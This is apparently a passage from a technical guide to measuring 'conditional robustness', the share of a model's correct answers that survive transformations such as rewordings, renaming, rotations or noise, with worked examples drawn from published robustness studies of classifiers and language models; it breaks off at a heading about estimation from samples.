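Aditi's circuit study reports both kinds of measure for the same tests. The programs describe circuits that assign values under certain conditions. A simple program might set x to y if a is true, and otherwise set x to z if b is true. The assertion for the second assignment must state that b is true and a is false, so a model that mentions only b has missed a condition.

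Aditi started with a public dataset of 20,000 records, kept programs built from nested or branching conditions, and removed those that couldn't be split reliably into separate assignments. From the remaining 9,157, Aditi drew 40 programs with different structures. These contained 295 assignments, referred to as "behaviours" in the results. Aditi gave two code-writing models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, each program in its original form and three rewritten forms. The first rewrite reversed the order of conditions, so that "a and b and c" became "c and b and a". This was possible in only 38 programs, with 280 behaviours. The second replaced the names with neutral ones, and the third added redundant brackets.

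A scoring program restored the original names before marking the answers, so a model couldn't fail just for using the new ones. It then tested for logical equivalence by trying every combination of true and false values. The drop rates in the table below are calculated from the counts, and a negative rate means that accuracy rose.

| Model and rewrite | Accuracy before and after | Lost | Gained | Loss rate | Drop rate |
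|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reordering | 70.0% to 67.1% | 19 | 11 | 9.7% | 4.1% |
| Qwen, renaming | 69.8% to 68.8% | 21 | 18 | 10.2% | 1.5% |
| Qwen, brackets | 69.8% to 58.6% | 45 | 12 | 21.8% | 16.0% |
| DeepSeek, reordering | 53.2% to 58.2% | 24 | 38 | 16.1% | −9.4% |
| DeepSeek, renaming | 53.9% to 63.7% | 31 | 60 | 19.5% | −18.2% |
| DeepSeek, brackets | 53.9% to 49.8% | 43 | 31 | 27.0% | 7.5% |

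Both models lost some right answers under every rewrite, with loss rates from 9.7% to 27.0%. The drop rates vary much more and can rank the models in the opposite order. Under the added brackets, Qwen's drop rate is more than twice DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek lost a larger share of its right answers. DeepSeek's total fell less because it also gained 31 new right answers, which offset most of its losses, while Qwen gained 12.

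Renaming produced the widest gap between the two measures. DeepSeek lost 31 of its 159 right answers (19.5%) but gained 60 new ones, equal to 37.7% of the original 159, so its drop rate is 19.5% − 37.7% = −18.2%. Aditi suggests that descriptive names may mislead the model in some programs and help it in others, but the experiment didn't test this.

Aditi also read 30 of the lost answers, five for each combination of model and rewrite, to check for scoring mistakes, and found none. In two cases the model had merged several assignments into one assertion, which the instructions forbade, and many of the others had dropped or reversed a condition. In one of these, reordering the conditions led Qwen to omit the requirement that an earlier branch be false. Adding brackets caused the highest loss rate in both models, even though the brackets should, if anything, have made the logic easier to follow.

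The study is a small, single-author preprint with wide confidence intervals. It shows that large losses can occur when accuracy rises, but it tested only 40 programs and two fairly small models, too few to establish how often this happens. The programs also came from a partly synthetic dataset, so results for industrial circuit designs could differ.

### Similar cases in ordinary text

A preview of another study suggests the same thing happens with everyday spelling mistakes. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes a tool from IBM Research that makes 68 kinds of small edit to text. One edit swaps commonly confused words, such as "their" and "there" or "its" and "it's". In tests on multiple-choice questions, this edit had almost no net effect on any model's accuracy, yet it changed about fifty of each model's answers. It altered only the question, not the answer options.

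If all fifty answers changed between right and wrong, a net effect near zero would mean roughly 25 losses and 25 gains per model. Calculating a loss rate would also require the number of questions each model originally got right. This is weaker evidence than Aditi's full table because Tran presents the result as a preview of a separate study still in progress, and the paper evaluates the editing tool.

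Zhang and colleagues put invented words in front of test questions, and their results give better evidence about recent models. With the padding, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite improved by 8.5 points on a test of difficult science questions. But on the 10% of questions that the padding harmed most, its success rate fell by an average of 21.5 points, after a correction for random variation. Mistral Large 3 lost 3.0 points overall on the same test and 53.2 points on its worst-affected 10% of questions. These figures are changes in the chance of a right answer, so they aren't loss rates.

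### When accuracy on the changed inputs is the right measure

For someone who will only ever meet transformed inputs, the relevant number is b. Suppose a company is choosing between two classifiers for a camera in a place that is always foggy, and tests both on the same 1,000 photographs with and without artificial fog:

| | Right without fog | Retained | Gained | Right in fog | CR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
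| Classifier A | 900 | 720 | 0 | 720 | 80% |
| Classifier B | 600 | 540 | 100 | 640 | 90% |

B keeps a larger share of its right answers, but A is right more often in fog. The company should choose A because the camera will never take a clear picture, so it doesn't matter that A would have recognised another 180 objects without the fog. Hendrycks and Dietterich had this kind of use in mind when they proposed measuring accuracy on corrupted images, since classifiers often have to work with poor ones.

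By the same reasoning, a transformation that causes many losses can still be worth using. An engineering team starting a new project with DeepSeek, with no earlier assertions to preserve, would have a reason to use neutral names throughout, because the model's total accuracy was higher with them in Aditi's results. The 31 losses would matter only to a team that had relied on the answers to the original descriptions.

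If 70% of the pictures are clear and the rest are foggy, the expected accuracy is 0.7a + 0.3b, which again uses only totals, so a mixture alone doesn't make CR necessary. CR becomes relevant when the same item returns in a different form and someone expects the earlier success to carry over. For example, an engineer might check a generated assertion, rename the signals and generate it again without repeating the check.

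## Average and worst case over many transformations

A photograph can shift, tilt or darken, and a question can have many wordings. To test several such changes at once, a tester makes k variants of each input and records which ones the model answers correctly. Let s(x) be the share of variants of x that it gets right, so a model that is right on nine variants out of ten has s(x) = 0.9. Two measures summarise these shares over the inputs that the model originally got right:

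average CR = the mean of s(x)

worst-case CR = the share of inputs with s(x) = 1

Average CR is the probability that a right answer survives one variant picked at random, while worst-case CR is the probability that it survives all of them. Both assume that the input's correct answer is the same for every variant. Worst-case CR is especially sensitive to errors in this assumption, because one variant that changes the correct answer is enough to make an input fail.

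If every input has all k variants, average CR also equals the mean of the k separate CRs. The two can differ when some variants are missing, as in Aditi's circuit test, where only 38 of the 40 programs had conditions to reorder.

Some transformations form a continuous range, such as all rotations up to 15 degrees. The tester then needs a probability distribution over the range, and s(x) becomes the probability that the model answers correctly under a rotation drawn from that distribution. For worst-case CR, the tester needs only the limits of the range.

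The word "conditional" can also refer to the choice of transformations. *Evaluating perturbation robustness of generative systems that use COBOL code inputs* (2025) measures how often a checker's verdict changes across variants of a program. Its "perturbation-conditional robustness" is an average for particular methods of altering the program, so the condition is the method rather than a correct original answer.

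### One average, many worst cases

Suppose a model originally got 100 inputs right, and each has ten variants. It answers 950 of the 1,000 variants correctly, so its average CR is 0.95. Its worst-case CR depends on how the 50 losses are spread over the inputs:

| Where the 50 losses fall | Inputs with at least one loss | Worst-case CR |
|---|---|---|
| All ten variants of five inputs | 5 | 0.95 |
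| Independently, with a 5% chance for each variant | about 40 | about 0.60 |
| One variant each of 50 inputs | 50 | 0.50 |

The middle figure is 0.95¹⁰, the chance of surviving ten independent risks of 5%. In general, if A is the average CR,

max(0, 1 − k(1 − A)) ≤ worst-case CR ≤ A

The lower limit applies when the model loses its correct answer on at most one variant of each input, and the upper limit applies when it loses the correct answer on every variant of each affected input. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar inequality for changes in a model's output, in which the worst change within a given distance succeeds at least as often as a random one.

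Adding variants can lower worst-case CR but never raise it. With 20 variants and the same average of 0.95, worst-case CR would be 0.36 if losses were independent, and could be as low as zero if they were not. A worst-case figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the number and type of variants are also reported.

In practice, accuracy losses tend to cluster on certain images. *Understanding Local Robustness of Deep Neural Networks under Natural Variations* (2020) defines an image's "neighbour accuracy" as the share of its slightly altered versions that a network classifies correctly. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, 42% of test images had a neighbour accuracy below 0.75, and 20% were below 0.50. The network therefore classified every altered version correctly for at most 58% of the images. All these percentages are of the full test set, including any images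 the network originally got wrong.

The same images also tended to be fragile for different networks. For 60% of CIFAR-10 images, neighbour accuracy differed by less than 0.2 between any two of the networks tested. An average over the whole test set would not show which images are fragile, but listing the neighbour accuracy for each image would.

### Scores based on the worst variant

Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, tested 30 language models on altered text, with mild changes such as different capitalisation and common misspellings. Their benchmark, known as HELM, gives each question the lowest score that the model gets on any version of it. The unchanged question always counts as one of the versions. If answers are simply right or wrong, a model gets credit only when it is right on the original and on every variant, so

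HELM robustness score = a × worst-case CR

For example, if a model gets 800 of 1,000 originals right and 480 of those stay correct on every variant, its worst-case CR is 60% and its HELM score is 48%. Readers can recover worst-case CR by dividing the HELM score by the baseline accuracy, which is 80% here.

High baseline accuracy can make up for fragility in this score. A model with 90% accuracy and a worst-case CR of 60% scores 54%, as does a model with 60% accuracy and a worst-case CR of 90%. Liang and colleagues found that accuracy and robustness correlated strongly across their tests. Some of that correlation is expected, because accuracy is a factor in the robustness score.

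The product rule fails when answers can earn partial credit. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, the language model TNLG v2's score fell from 72.6% to 38.9% in the worst case. HELM scores these answers by how many words they share with a reference answer, so the ratio of 54% is the proportion of the score that remained, not the proportion of right answers that survived. The result is also dated, since the model is from 2022.

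The traffic-sign scores of Berghoff et al. are worst-case CRs, which exclude images the network misclassified before any transformation. Their two networks had accuracies of 99.0% and 97.4%, and both scored at least 93.9% for rotations, one type of random noise, and colour changes such as brightness.

The more accurate network was not always the more robust. When every pixel could change independently by a small amount, the network with 97.4% accuracy kept its correct answer for about half of the signs, while the one with 99.0% accuracy did so for almost none. These networks date from 2021, and Berghoff et al. trained them with limited resources, so the scores don't describe the systems in today's cars.

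Combining two transformations can cause failures that neither causes alone. In one experiment, the score was 94.7% for shifting the image, 93.0% for rescaling it, and 85.5% for doing both. At most 5.3% of signs failed under some shift and at most 7.0% under some rescaling, so no more than 12.3% failed under either one alone. In the combined test, 14.5% failed. If all three tests covered the same ranges, at least 2.2% of the signs survived every shift and every rescaling but failed under some combination of the two.

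### Random and worst rotations

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) measured both average and worst-case robustness on the same networks in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*. They rotated images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about 10% of their size in each direction. One test used a single random combination for each image, another used the worst of ten random combinations, and a third searched a grid of 775 combinations (five horizontal shifts, five vertical shifts and 31 rotations).

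| Accuracy of the standard network | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged images | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random combination | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Worst of ten | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Worst on the grid | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

These figures are accuracies over all images. The grid is evenly spaced, so it includes the unchanged image. Dividing the last row by the first therefore gives a worst-case CR of 26% for the digits, 3% for CIFAR-10 and 41% for ImageNet.

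The accuracy under one random combination gives only a range for average CR. Using the bounds derived earlier, average CR is between 94% and 95% for the digits, between 58% and 66% for CIFAR-10, and between 52% and 83% for ImageNet. A correct answer on CIFAR-10 therefore had roughly a 60% chance of surviving a random combination, but only 3% of correct answers survived every combination in the grid.

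Errors also cluster in these results. If every ImageNet picture had the same 63.4% chance of being classified correctly under each random combination, independently of the others, only about 1% would be right under all ten, but 47.8% were. Of the digits the network originally classified correctly, nearly three quarters were misclassified somewhere on the grid, but only about 10% on at least a fifth of it.

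Training can improve average accuracy without helping much in the worst case. When Engstrom and colleagues added random rotations and shifts to the training of the ImageNet network, its accuracy under a random combination rose from 63.4% to 68.6%, but its worst-case accuracy on the grid rose only from 31.4% to 32.9%. Training on the worst of ten random combinations raised the grid accuracy to 52.8%. The resulting network was right on 76.1% of unchanged images, so its worst-case CR was 69%.

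The measured worst case also depends on how well the tester searches. Engstrom and colleagues tried searching with the network's gradients, which indicate how small changes to the rotation and shift would affect its error. On CIFAR-10 this left accuracy at 62.7%, slightly higher than under a single random rotation and shift. The angles that caused errors often fell in separate ranges, so a step-by-step search could easily miss them, as could a test of only the largest rotations.

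Measured worst-case CR is an upper limit on its value over the full range of transformations, because a search can miss failures. Searching a finer grid can show whether the limit is close to the true value. In similar experiments, *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) found that accuracy was only slightly lower on a grid of 7,500 combinations than on a coarser one.

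An attack's success rate is 1 minus worst-case CR if the attack finds a failure whenever one exists. The grid search succeeded on 97% of the CIFAR-10 images that the network originally got right. A weaker search misses more failures, which makes the same network look more robust.

All these networks are old, and the figures are now useful mainly to show how far apart the average and the worst case can be.

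### Ordinary variation and adversaries

Average CR suits changes that happen by chance, provided the tester weights them by how often they occur. Suppose a camera on a loose bracket tilts slightly 90% of the time and sharply the other 10%, and a classifier's CR is 99% for slight tilts and 60% for sharp ones. Its average CR is 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 60% = 95.1%. Weighting the two equally would give 79.5%, which would be correct only if the camera tilted sharply half the time.

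Worst-case CR suits an adversary who can try many changes and use whichever one works. A single failing variant is enough for such a person, however rare it would be by chance. Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition*, describe a German standard that draws a similar line, treating deliberate attacks as a matter of security and natural corruption as a matter of safety. (Their abbreviation "CR" stands for corruption robustness, a different idea from conditional robustness.)

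Reporting average CR as worst-case CR, or the reverse, can mislead readers. A model with an average CR of 95% over ten variants could still be defeated on half of the inputs it originally got right by an adversary who chooses the variant. The worst-case CR of 3% on CIFAR-10 might suggest that almost any small rotation or shift would make the network's correct answers wrong, although most of them survived a random one.

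"Worst case" can also mean the worst result over a short list of ordinary changes. HELM's score uses a few fixed changes because searching for damaging text separately for each model would have required too many queries. An adversary could therefore do more damage than the score indicates.

The worst of several variants can matter even when nobody is attacking. If a system sees ten random variants of the same object and a single mistake causes harm, its operator needs to know how often all ten answers are right. The operator can't work this out from average CR, because the average may be the same whether losses cluster on a few objects or are spread over many.

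### Probabilistic robustness

Engineers often want a standard that is stricter than an average but doesn't require the model to succeed on every variant. In *Robustness of Neural Networks*, Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019) argued that a guarantee covering all inputs is too strong for practical networks, since real inputs don't usually come from an adversary. They proposed "probabilistic robustness", which requires a network to be robust with probability at least 1 − ε over the inputs it is likely to receive, where ε is a small tolerance.

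In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) sample random perturbations of one image at a time and estimate the probability that the network's label changes. If the original label was right and the perturbations don't change the image's correct label, this is the probability of losing the right answer, or 1 − s(x). Averaging s(x) over all images the network originally labelled correctly gives average CR.

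A tester can also set a tolerance and count the originally right inputs whose chance of failure is no higher than that tolerance. With a tolerance of zero, this is worst-case CR over a finite list of variants. A small tolerance can change the result a lot. In the example with 50 losses, suppose the tester accepts one failure in ten variants. If the losses fall on 50 different inputs, all 100 inputs pass, compared with 50 under the worst-case rule. If they fall on all ten variants of five inputs, 95 pass under both rules.

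Tolerating a small chance of failure also makes guarantees easier to obtain. *PROVEN* (2018) certifies a lower bound on the robustness of image classifiers when the noise follows a known distribution. Requiring 99.99% confidence instead of a worst-case guarantee raised the certified bound by up to 78.9% for small networks and 32.8% for large ones.

### Estimating very small chances of failure

A tester can estimate the chance of failure directly by drawing many random perturbations and counting the failures, but this works badly when failures are rare. If the chance is four in a billion, the tester needs 250 million draws on average to see one failure, and about 25 billion to estimate the chance to within roughly 10%.

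Webb and colleagues used multi-level splitting, which breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones. For each perturbed image, the tester compares the network's scores for the different labels and subtracts the score of the original label from the highest score of any other. This gap is negative while the original label still wins, and it reaches zero when the network fails. The procedure then runs as follows:

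1. Draw 10,000 random perturbations of the image and rank them by their gaps.
2. Keep the 1,000 that come closest to failure. The smallest gap among them becomes the first level, which a random perturbation has about a one-in-ten chance of reaching.
3. Copy the survivors until there are 10,000 again, then move each copy through a series of small random steps, rejecting any step that would take it back below the level. A further rule for accepting steps keeps the copies representative of the perturbations above that level.
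4. Rank the new perturbations and repeat, raising the level each time. When the level reaches zero, count the share that have failed.

The estimated chance of failure is the product of the shares from all the rounds. If eight rounds each keep one tenth of the copies and 40% fail in the last round, the estimate is 0.1⁸ × 0.4, or four in a billion. With 1,000 small steps per copy, as Webb and colleagues used, this takes about 80 million runs of the network, compared with the 25 billion draws needed for a good direct estimate.

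They checked the method on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification, which proves mathematically whether a failure is possible, had already shown that 172 of 500 properties of this network could fail and the other 328 could not. Splitting classified all 500 correctly. Plain sampling with ten billion draws missed eight of the rarest failures and took about three minutes per run, while splitting took about three seconds.

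If no failure is possible, the level never reaches zero, so the procedure would run forever. The tester therefore stops once the estimate falls below a chosen minimum and reports zero. A result of zero doesn't rule out failures rarer than that minimum. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary might find such a failure, and suggest that the distance to the nearest failure may then matter more than how common failures are.

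The method also needs a score of how close the network is to failing and a way to make small random moves. Both are straightforward for pixel noise but harder to supply for paraphrases, where a small change of wording may have no obvious intermediate steps.

### Sets with no original

When two versions of an input are equally good, a tester can report CR in both directions. For a larger set, such as four wordings of an instruction, the tester can use each wording as the reference in turn.

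Suppose there are m wordings, and let c be the number under which the model answers a particular question correctly. Each of those c right answers can be compared with the answers under the other m − 1 wordings, of which c − 1 are also right. Adding up over all questions gives

average CR = Σ c(c − 1) / Σ c(m − 1)

For example, suppose a model answers 100 questions, each under four wordings. It gets 60 questions right under all four, 20 under exactly two and 20 under none, which makes 280 right answers. Comparing each right answer with the model's answers to the other three wordings of the same question gives 840 comparisons. In 760 of them the other answer is also right, so average CR is 90.5%. For worst-case CR, a right answer counts only if the other three are right too. This is true of 240 of the 280, so worst-case CR is 85.7%.

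*Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) also uses no fixed original. It compares the embeddings of altered versions of each image, which are the lists of numbers a model uses to represent them, and scores the image by the largest difference between any two. This measures how much the representation changes, not whether any answer is right.

A single reference wording can be very misleading when accuracy varies between wordings. Liang and colleagues found that details of the prompt could move a model's accuracy on the same task from 30% to 80%. If the model kept all its correct answers when switched from the weaker prompt to the stronger one, CR would be 100% with the weaker prompt as the reference but only 30 / 80 = 37.5% with the stronger.

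The formula above would give 54.5% for these two prompts, because the stronger one produces more correct answers and so gets more weight. To count both prompts equally, a tester can take the plain mean of the two CRs, which is 68.75%. Testers should report the weights they chose with the result, preferably alongside the separate figures.

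## Whether the transformation keeps the right answer

Conditional robustness (CR) assumes that the transformation preserves the correct label. Turning a picture of a 6 upside down violates this assumption, because it produces a picture of a 9. A classifier that answers "6" before the turn and "9" after it is right both times, but CR would count the second answer as wrong.

Transformations can affect the right answer in four ways:

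| Effect on the right answer | Example | How to score the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps it by construction | Renaming a program's variables consistently | Against the original answer |
| Usually keeps it | Paraphrasing a question or slightly blurring a photograph | Against the original answer, after checking the pair |
| Destroys it | Covering a photograph in heavy noise | Leave the pair out of CR |
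| Changes it in a known way | Turning a 6 upside down | Against the new answer |

Renaming variables consistently is guaranteed to keep the right answer unless a new name already belongs to another variable, which would merge the two variables. Paraphrasing has no such guarantee, because a paraphrase's meaning depends on how readers understand it.

The same transformation can belong in different rows for different inputs. A half turn changes a 6 into a 9 but leaves an 8 as an 8. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, therefore classify each change by whether it alters the label given by an "oracle", a trusted labeller such as a person. They call the change "semantic" if it does and a "nuisance" if it doesn't.

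Limiting the size of changes doesn't ensure that the right answer stays the same. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) show two altered versions of a goldfinch photograph that differ from the original by the same amount on a standard measure of pixel change. One has faint random noise and still shows a goldfinch, while the other has a pineapple where the bird was. They also prove that building a distance measure that always places images with the same label closer together than images with different labels is as hard as building a perfect classifier.

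### How invalid pairs bias the result

Call a pair invalid if the original answer is no longer right after the transformation. Let i be the share of invalid pairs among those the model originally got right, v the CR on the valid pairs, and u the share of invalid pairs on which the model still gives the old answer, which the scoring wrongly marks as correct. Then

measured CR = (1 − i) × v + i × u

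Suppose 4% of the pairs are invalid. The model keeps 97% of its answers on the valid pairs and gives the old answer on 25% of the invalid ones, as it might by guessing among four options. Measured CR is then 0.96 × 0.97 + 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.941, an apparent loss rate of 5.9%. The invalid pairs cause about half of this loss, contributing 0.04 × 0.75 = 3.0 percentage points, and the valid pairs contribute the other 2.9.

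Rearranging the formula gives the size of the error:

v − measured CR = i × (v − u)

Invalid pairs usually make a model look less robust, because models usually keep their old answer less often on invalid pairs than on valid ones. The score drops less for a model that tends to ignore changes in meaning, and this can reverse a ranking. Suppose model A keeps its answer on 97% of valid pairs and 10% of invalid ones, while model B keeps its answer on 95% and 90%. If 4% of the pairs are invalid, A's measured conditional robustness is 93.5% and B's is 94.8%, so B ranks higher even though A did better on both kinds of pair.

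A tester who knows i but not u can still find limits for v, since u must lie between 0 and 1. For example, if the measured CR is 0.941 and 4% of pairs are invalid, v is between 0.939 and 0.980.

Reading the lost answers is a quick way to find invalid pairs. In the first example, 1,000 pairs would produce about 59 losses, about 30 of them from invalid pairs. Removing those 30 raises CR to 941 / 970, or 97.0%, which is almost exactly the true value. The shortcut works badly for model B, which gives the old answer on 36 of its 40 invalid pairs, so reading its losses would reveal only the other four.

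### Human performance as the yardstick

For images, testers can measure how much change people tolerate and hold models to the same range. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a change that doesn't affect a person's decision shouldn't affect a machine's.

The "visual change" score measures the change that people see, rather than the transformation's setting, because the same setting can have opposite effects on different pictures. The same increase in brightness can reveal an object in a dark photograph and hide one in a bright photograph. The score is zero if the change is invisible or improves the picture. Otherwise, it is 1 minus visual information fidelity, an existing measure of how much of the original picture's information survives.

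About 2,000 people then took part in an online experiment with eight transformations, including frost, blur and JPEG compression. They saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose between "car" and "not car". The researchers used 1,000 pairs of original and altered pictures for each transformation and collected five answers per picture, or 80,000 answers in all. They sorted the pairs by visual change and looked for the point where human performance fell significantly. For frost, accuracy held until the visual change reached 0.84, and agreement with the answers given to the originals held until it reached 0.91.

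Hu and colleagues use these limits in two requirements:

- Correctness-preservation: within the range where human accuracy holds, the model's accuracy must be at least as high on altered images as on the originals (b ≥ a).
- Prediction-preservation: within the range where human answers stay the same, the model must keep its original label at least as often as it does on barely altered images. Testing this requires no correct labels.

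Neither requirement is equivalent to a minimum CR. Correctness-preservation compares totals, so gained answers can offset lost ones, and prediction-preservation includes images the model originally got wrong. A tester could apply the human limits to CR by calculating it only on images within the tolerated range. The experiment doesn't provide a human CR for comparison, because no participant saw two versions of the same picture.

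None of the 13 classifiers that Hu and colleagues tested met either requirement with 95% confidence. Some shortfalls were tiny, such as ResNet-50's drop in accuracy from 99.5% to 99.1% under random noise. The statistical test was also strict. To allow for sampling error, it required models to score higher on the altered images than on the originals. ResNet-50 needed to gain about one point, but its original accuracy left room for only half a point. Failing the test is therefore weak evidence that a model is less reliable than people. But other shortfalls were much larger, with accuracy falling up to eight points short on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast.

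The human limits apply only to pictures and tasks similar to those tested. For the small, blurry pictures in CIFAR-10, the frost limit for accuracy was 0.61 instead of 0.84. The limits also describe averages, so some pictures within the range may have become unrecognisable. People given more than a fifth of a second might also recognise pictures beyond it.

A sharp limit also leaves out images that only some people can still recognise. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, instead compared models with people over the full range, from an untouched picture to one with no visual information left. They recruited 7,718 participants and used 14 corruptions and 16 categories. Their main score plots accuracy against visual change and measures how far the model's curve falls below the human one:

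human-relative score = 1 − (area where people lead) / (area under the human curve)

If people averaged 80% over the range and the model averaged 8 points lower, without exceeding them anywhere in it, the score would be 1 − 8 / 80 = 0.9. No model matched people over the whole range in both accuracy and consistency. The visual-change scale covers only pixel changes such as noise and blur, so it can't be used to set a limit for rotations.

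### When a model keeps an answer it should change

Excessive invariance is the failure to change an answer when the right answer has changed. A test that assumes the transformation keeps the right answer counts the unchanged answer as a success.

Jacobsen and colleagues demonstrated it with an ImageNet classifier that they could run backwards to turn its internal numbers into a picture. They combined the 1,000 class scores from one photograph with the remaining numbers from another, and ran the network in reverse. The resulting picture looked like the second photograph, but the classifier gave it exactly the same probability for every class as it gave the first. They also produced pictures like this for an ordinary classifier that they couldn't run backwards, though the scores matched only approximately.

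Tramèr and colleagues found the same failure with small changes to handwritten digits. For each digit, their program searched for the most similar image of a different digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and used the differences to alter the original. Changing 20 pixels turned one 3 into a 5. Forty people labelled the results, and the researchers counted an alteration as successful if at least 70% agreed on the same new digit. This happened for 55 of 100 images when the program could change a few pixels by any amount. When it could change any number of pixels, each by at most 0.4 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, it succeeded on 37 of 100. One of the researchers edited 50 images by hand within the same limit and succeeded on 88%.

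They tested the images with the 0.4 limit on a classifier that had been mathematically proven to keep the correct label on 87% of test images under any change within that limit. On the 100 images altered by the program, it gave the original label 96% of the time but matched people's labels only 63% of the time. On the hand-edited images, it matched people's labels only 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed the original label even for images that people now saw as a different digit.

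Classifiers that resisted ordinary attacks better did worse on this test. When the program stayed within the 0.4 limit and changed the digit that people saw, a classifier with no special defence agreed with people 51% of the time. A classifier trained to resist changes of up to 0.3 agreed 16% of the time, and another robust design 8%. The researchers used a very simple task because nobody had yet trained classifiers to resist such large changes on more complex images.

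### Scoring against the new right answer

The definition of CR can cover label-changing transformations if testers score T(x) against its own right answer. Let y′ be the right answer to the transformed input:

extended CR = P(f(T(x)) = y′ | f(x) = y)

When the transformation preserves the label, y′ = y and the measure is the ordinary CR. If the transformed input has no right answer, for example because of heavy noise, y′ doesn't exist and the pair drops out of the numerator and the denominator. Tramèr and colleagues put such inputs in a separate "garbage class".

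Suppose a classifier correctly labels 200 pictures of a 6. After a half turn, it answers "9" for 150 of them, "6" for 40 and something else for the other ten. Its extended CR is 75%. The original formula gives 20%, because it counts the 40 outdated answers as successes and the 150 correct ones as losses. The 20% is still worth reporting, but as the rate at which the model failed to update its answer.

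Testers should report label-preserving and label-changing pairs separately. A model that never changes its answer scores 100% on the first kind and 0% on the second, and a combined average would depend mostly on how many of each the tester included. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) uses both kinds to test language models that grade other models' answers. It reformats or paraphrases answers, which should leave the grade unchanged, and rewrites answers to clearly break the grading rules, which should reverse the verdict.

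When a transformation changes the right answer, scoring the pair requires a new answer for the altered input. A rule can supply that answer for rotated digits, but Tramèr and colleagues needed people to label their altered images.

### Checking that paraphrases keep their meaning

Studies of language models can avoid some invalid pairs by limiting what they change. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) rewords the question but not the answer options, so the correct letter stays the same. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) also keeps the options in their original order and tells the paraphrasing model not to use negations.

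Many studies then use another language model to judge whether the meaning has stayed the same. *Same Question, Different Answers* instructs the judge to check that the new question has the same constraints and assumptions as the original and could replace it in the same context. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) counts a wrong answer as a robustness failure only if a judge has accepted the paraphrase as equivalent. The denominator of the loss rate must also exclude rejected pairs. If a judge rejects 400 of 1,000 pairs and the model loses the correct answer on 60 of the remaining 600, its loss rate is 10%, not 6%.

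*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the more detailed checks. The researchers count an edit as meaning-preserving if the expected answer stays the same and no information needed to reach it is missing. They focused on the four kinds of edit most likely to break this rule: typing errors, deleted function words, merged words and split words. GPT-5 judged 2,400 pairs of original and edited text and flagged five (0.2%). These edits had damaged crucial phrases such as "greater than" or removed words such as "of" that connected two quantities.

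Three experts labelled a smaller sample, and their labels matched those of the judge, GPT-5, 94% of the time. If GPT-5 flagged as few pairs in that sample as it did overall, nearly all the disagreements were pairs that the experts considered altered and GPT-5 accepted. The invalid share for these edits could then be close to 6%, higher than the share GPT-5 flagged. Claude Opus 4.5 lost an average of 6.5 points of accuracy under the most damaging word-level edit on each test, and invalid pairs might explain part of that loss.

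For paraphrases, Romanou and colleagues used GPT-4o to write the new questions and to rate them on a five-point scale. Its ratings matched the rounded average of three human ratings 83% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.678. High raw agreement is easy here because about 98% of the human ratings were 4 or 5. The researchers therefore mixed in deliberately poor paraphrases to make sure raters used the whole scale. Such examples can also show how many poor paraphrases a judge catches, which matters more than its overall agreement with people.

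Even an imperfect judge can reduce the bias. Suppose a judge catches half of the invalid pairs in the earlier example, where 4% were invalid, and wrongly rejects 5% of the valid ones. Of 1,000 pairs, 912 valid and 20 invalid ones remain, and measured CR rises from 94.1% to 95.5%, about halfway to the true 97%. This assumes the wrongly rejected pairs are no harder than the rest. If the judge tends to reject rewordings that change the text a lot, the result describes only how the model handles smaller changes.

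Judges can disagree widely about what to reject. *You Didn't Have to Say it Like that* (2026), a study of what models learn from paraphrased text, used GPT-5-mini to check GPT-4o-mini's decisions. The second judge rejected only 1.1% to 2.1% of the paraphrases that the first had accepted. The rate of the opposite disagreement, where the first judge rejected a paraphrase and the second accepted it, ranged from 8% to 52%. Even when two judges agree, both may be wrong, since they may overlook the same changes. In Tran's study of small text edits, one judge labeled "What is the capital of France" and a rewrite beginning "Why did the capital of France" as "same".

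The wording of the judge's instructions can also change its verdicts. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared verdicts under an original set of instructions and four paraphrases, and found low consistency. A tester can repeat the check with several wordings and have a person review the pairs that get mixed verdicts.

The smaller a measured loss is, the more checking it needs. Han and colleagues discarded ambiguous pairs but describe no check by independent annotators or a model judge. When they changed only how the numbers in mathematics problems were written, Mistral-7B went from right to wrong on 63.1% of the pairs. Invalid pairs could account for that figure only if the correct answer had changed in nearly two thirds of the rewritten problems, which is implausible for changes such as "60%" to "60 percent". But a few overlooked invalid pairs in every hundred could account for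 all of a 2% loss.

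## Estimating conditional robustness from a sample

Conditional robustness (CR) is a probability over a whole population of inputs, but testers see only a sample. The toy classifier kept 720 of its 800 correct answers, so its estimated CR on photographs of that kind is 90%. Another sample of 1,000 photographs would probably have given a slightly different figure.

The 90% figure would be exact and need no error bars if those 1,000 photographs were the only ones that mattered and the classifier always gave the same answer to the same photograph. Testers usually want to know about other inputs too, so Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test questions as a random draw from an unseen "super-population" of questions. The intervals below rest on the same assumption.

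### The procedure

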